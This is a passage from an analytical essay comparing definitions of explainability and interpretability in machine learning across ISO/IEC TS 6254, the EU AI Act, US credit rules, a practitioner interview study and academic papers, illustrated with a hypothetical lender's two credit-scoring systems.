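ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), defines explainability more specifically, as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Its stakeholders include developers, data providers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", who include the refused applicant. It also classifies the need for an explanation by the audience's expertise and by how complete and deep the information should be.

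This definition is close to the relational one from requirements engineering. It includes the system, the audience and the aspect (the reasons for behaviour), while the context is covered in the guidance that follows. ISO/IEC chose "explainability" as an umbrella term because the field's vocabulary was inconsistent and companies needed guidance that would work whichever word a regulation used. Under a note to the definition, methods for explainability include those that enable interpretations.

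With explainability as the umbrella term, readable models are one technical route to it and post hoc methods are another. System A is therefore explainable to a loan officer who can follow it, even without a separate method, which avoids the strange result of Fleisher's literal wording. But a lender can also follow the specification by attaching LIME to System B, so the specification doesn't support Rudin's rule that lenders should prefer readable models. Its headings include "post hoc interpretation" and "inherently interpretable components", so it still uses related words for the two things Rudin wants to keep apart.

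### What European law wants people to understand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Article 86 gives people affected by a deployer's decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The right applies if the decision relied on one of the high-risk systems the article covers, has legal or similarly serious effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

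Suppose the lender bought System B from a supplier. The two provisions then require different people to understand different things:

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information | The supplier | The lender |
| Who has to understand | The lender's staff, such as the loan officer | The refused applicant |
| What they have to understand | The output, 0.38 | The network's role in the refusal and the main elements of the refusal |
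| What might be enough | A manual that says 0.38 is the estimated chance of repayment, how often such estimates are wrong, and which files need a second look | A letter that says the estimate decided the matter, that two missed payments counted heavily, and that one fewer would have raised it to 0.55 |

The manual and the letter couldn't replace each other, since the manual covers when the officer should distrust an estimate and the letter covers why the lender refused the applicant. If the lender had built System B itself, it would have to provide both.

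"Interpret" in Article 13 is close to NIST's sense, because it concerns what an output means and how to use it. The officer might interpret 0.38 correctly without knowing which features produced it. But Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act therefore doesn't reserve interpretation for deployers and explanation for affected people. *GFGE* adds that the kind of explanation the Act requires depends on the context.

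Article 86 doesn't specify how much detail a refused applicant can demand. If the lender automatically refuses everyone below 0.5, its lawyer might argue that the estimate is the only main element, so a letter saying "you scored 0.38 and needed 0.5" is enough. The Act's preamble counts against this reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant can't dispute a clerk's mistake about missed payments if the letter doesn't mention them.

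American credit law is more explicit about the reasons. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, which requires a lender to disclose its principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender's network used only income, explaining a refusal by the applicant's postcode would break this rule, no matter how well postcodes predicted the network's outputs. A good refusal letter needs an explanation that is accurate, as the quoted wording requires, and also clear and meaningful, as Article 86 requires.

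The AI Act may not cover System A. According to its preamble, the Act isn't meant for systems that only carry out rules people wrote. If a manager chose the scorecard's points by judgement, the refused applicant probably has no right under Article 86, although they need the same information as an applicant refused by System B.

Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

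Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. It comes in a later chapter than the high-risk duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an applicant might claim that the right already exists. The lender could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule making credit scoring high-risk starts with the postponed duties. The lender's reading seems more natural, but relying on it without legal advice would be unwise.

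### What 15 practitioners meant by the words

The people who have to meet such requirements don't agree on what the two words mean either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in natural language processing, the technology for analysing and producing text. Seven accepted "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. Ten linked interpretability to understanding the model, including its inner workings, and ten said explainability means explaining a model's outputs, whatever happens inside it.

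At least two people accepted the words as interchangeable and still gave interpretability its own meaning, since 7 and 10 add up to 17. People may use them as synonyms in conversation and distinguish them only when asked for definitions.

The researchers contacted 94 experts. Of these, 14 expressed interest, and the researchers found one more through a referral. They list ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere count nine and six, perhaps because one person works in a research laboratory. They held the interviews by video between December 2023 and September 2024, with two researchers at each. They transcribed the recordings and grouped the answers into themes.

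The sample is too small to show how common either usage is. Even if the 15 specialists had been picked at random, a count of seven would be consistent with anything from about 21% to 73% of the profession. The participants were also volunteers, some of whom the researchers already knew. All of the participants received the questions in advance, and one question asked them to define the two terms and differentiate between them, which may have encouraged some to come up with a difference. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages.

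With those limits, the answers partly support the usual machine learning distinction. Like Rudin, most interviewees connected interpretability with the model and explainability with its outputs. But they didn't say an interpretable model has to be simple. One interviewee's account of interpretability included knowing how the weights are updated, and researchers who reverse-engineered System B would presumably make it interpretable in this sense. The answers fit NIST's framework badly, since it assigns a system's mechanisms to explainability.

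Interviewees from industry also had trouble working out what new regulations such as the AI Act required of them, and found that explanations they considered clear could confuse clients or project partners. Eleven of the 15 interviewees said the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The most common methods were SHAP, used by eight interviewees, and LIME, used by seven.

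### Does one property imply the other?

Researchers also disagree about how the two properties relate to each other. *GFGE*, a paper from October 2026, sorts the literature into three positions. Let $I$ mean that a model is interpretable and $E$ that it is explainable. The positions then have different consequences for System B with LIME attached:

| Position | In symbols | Consequence for System B with LIME |
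|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models can explain their outputs by default | $I \Rightarrow E$ | It can be explainable without being interpretable |
| Explainable models are interpretable by default | $E \Rightarrow I$ | If LIME makes it explainable, it is also interpretable |
| The words are interchangeable | $I \Leftrightarrow E$ | It is both or neither |

Raj (2025) holds the view in the top row, arguing in *Clarifying Model Transparency* that an interpretable model is by nature explainable, but an explainable one isn't necessarily interpretable.

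*GFGE* misleadingly labels this view "interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability". That label describes the claim in the middle row, that no model can be explainable without being interpretable. A lender that read only the label would conclude that System B can't be explainable until someone makes it interpretable, but Raj's view allows it to be explainable without that.

NIST's framework fits none of the rows, since it describes the two properties as distinct but mutually supportive and doesn't derive one from the other. As the paper acknowledges, it also can't show which position is most popular, because its literature was chosen for relevance to a new framework.

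Demichelis (2024; English translation 2026) uses the words in a more unusual way in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*. In this article, explainability means the absence of ambiguity that mathematics provides, while people can only interpret an opaque network. System A would therefore be explainable and System B at best interpretable, which reverses Rudin's labels.

The argument draws on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could refer to the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers, and the pointing doesn't settle which. Demichelis sees the same problem in the network that relied on snow to recognise wolves, since its training photographs didn't settle whether "wolf" referred to the animal or the snow. People who inspect the network's units face a related problem, because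 they can't tell what a value such as 0.42 stands for.

This is a good reason to say that reading a network involves interpretation, because it is unclear what the numbers inside the network refer to. The mathematics itself is not ambiguous, and System B always gives 0.38 for the same application. Demichelis also remarks that an explainable model may not be explainable for a particular community. Explainability then depends on the audience, which no longer fits a purely mathematical definition.

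### What a mismatch costs

Companies that sell software for overseeing AI also define the two words in different ways. According to Credo AI, interpretability describes how a model made a decision and explainability describes why, which reverses NIST's definitions. Holistic AI defines explainability as how far people can explain a model's internal mechanics in human terms, which is close to NIST's definition.

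Suppose the lender orders an "explainable credit model" from a supplier that uses the word as Credo AI does. The supplier delivers System B with LIME, which lists reasons for each refusal, and considers the contract fulfilled. But the lender's auditor works from NIST's framework and expects a description of the network's mechanisms. The loan officer finds that she can't rerun an application with one fewer missed payment, because nobody ordered that function. If the lender refuses 500 people a month and takes six months to renegotiate, 3,000 applicants get letters that leave out what would have changed the result.

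The opposite mistake can lead the lender to give up a useful model. If a regulator asks for an "interpretable" system in the sense of Article 13, and the lender understands the word as Rudin does, it may replace its network, System B, with System A, whose formula fits on one page. But if nobody has recorded how many people with a score of 5 repay their loans, the officer still can't tell what that score means for the lender's risk, so the new system doesn't meet the regulator's request.

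The lender can avoid both mistakes by writing the requirement without either word:

> A refused applicant who has read our letter can correctly predict System B's decision on at least eight of ten altered versions of their application.

This names a person (the refused applicant), an object (System B's decision on that person's application) and a test. The contract should also state how many applicants must pass, such as 80 out of a sample of 100. It needs a separate sentence for the loan officer, who might have to state what an estimate of 0.38 means and identify the files for which such estimates are unreliable.
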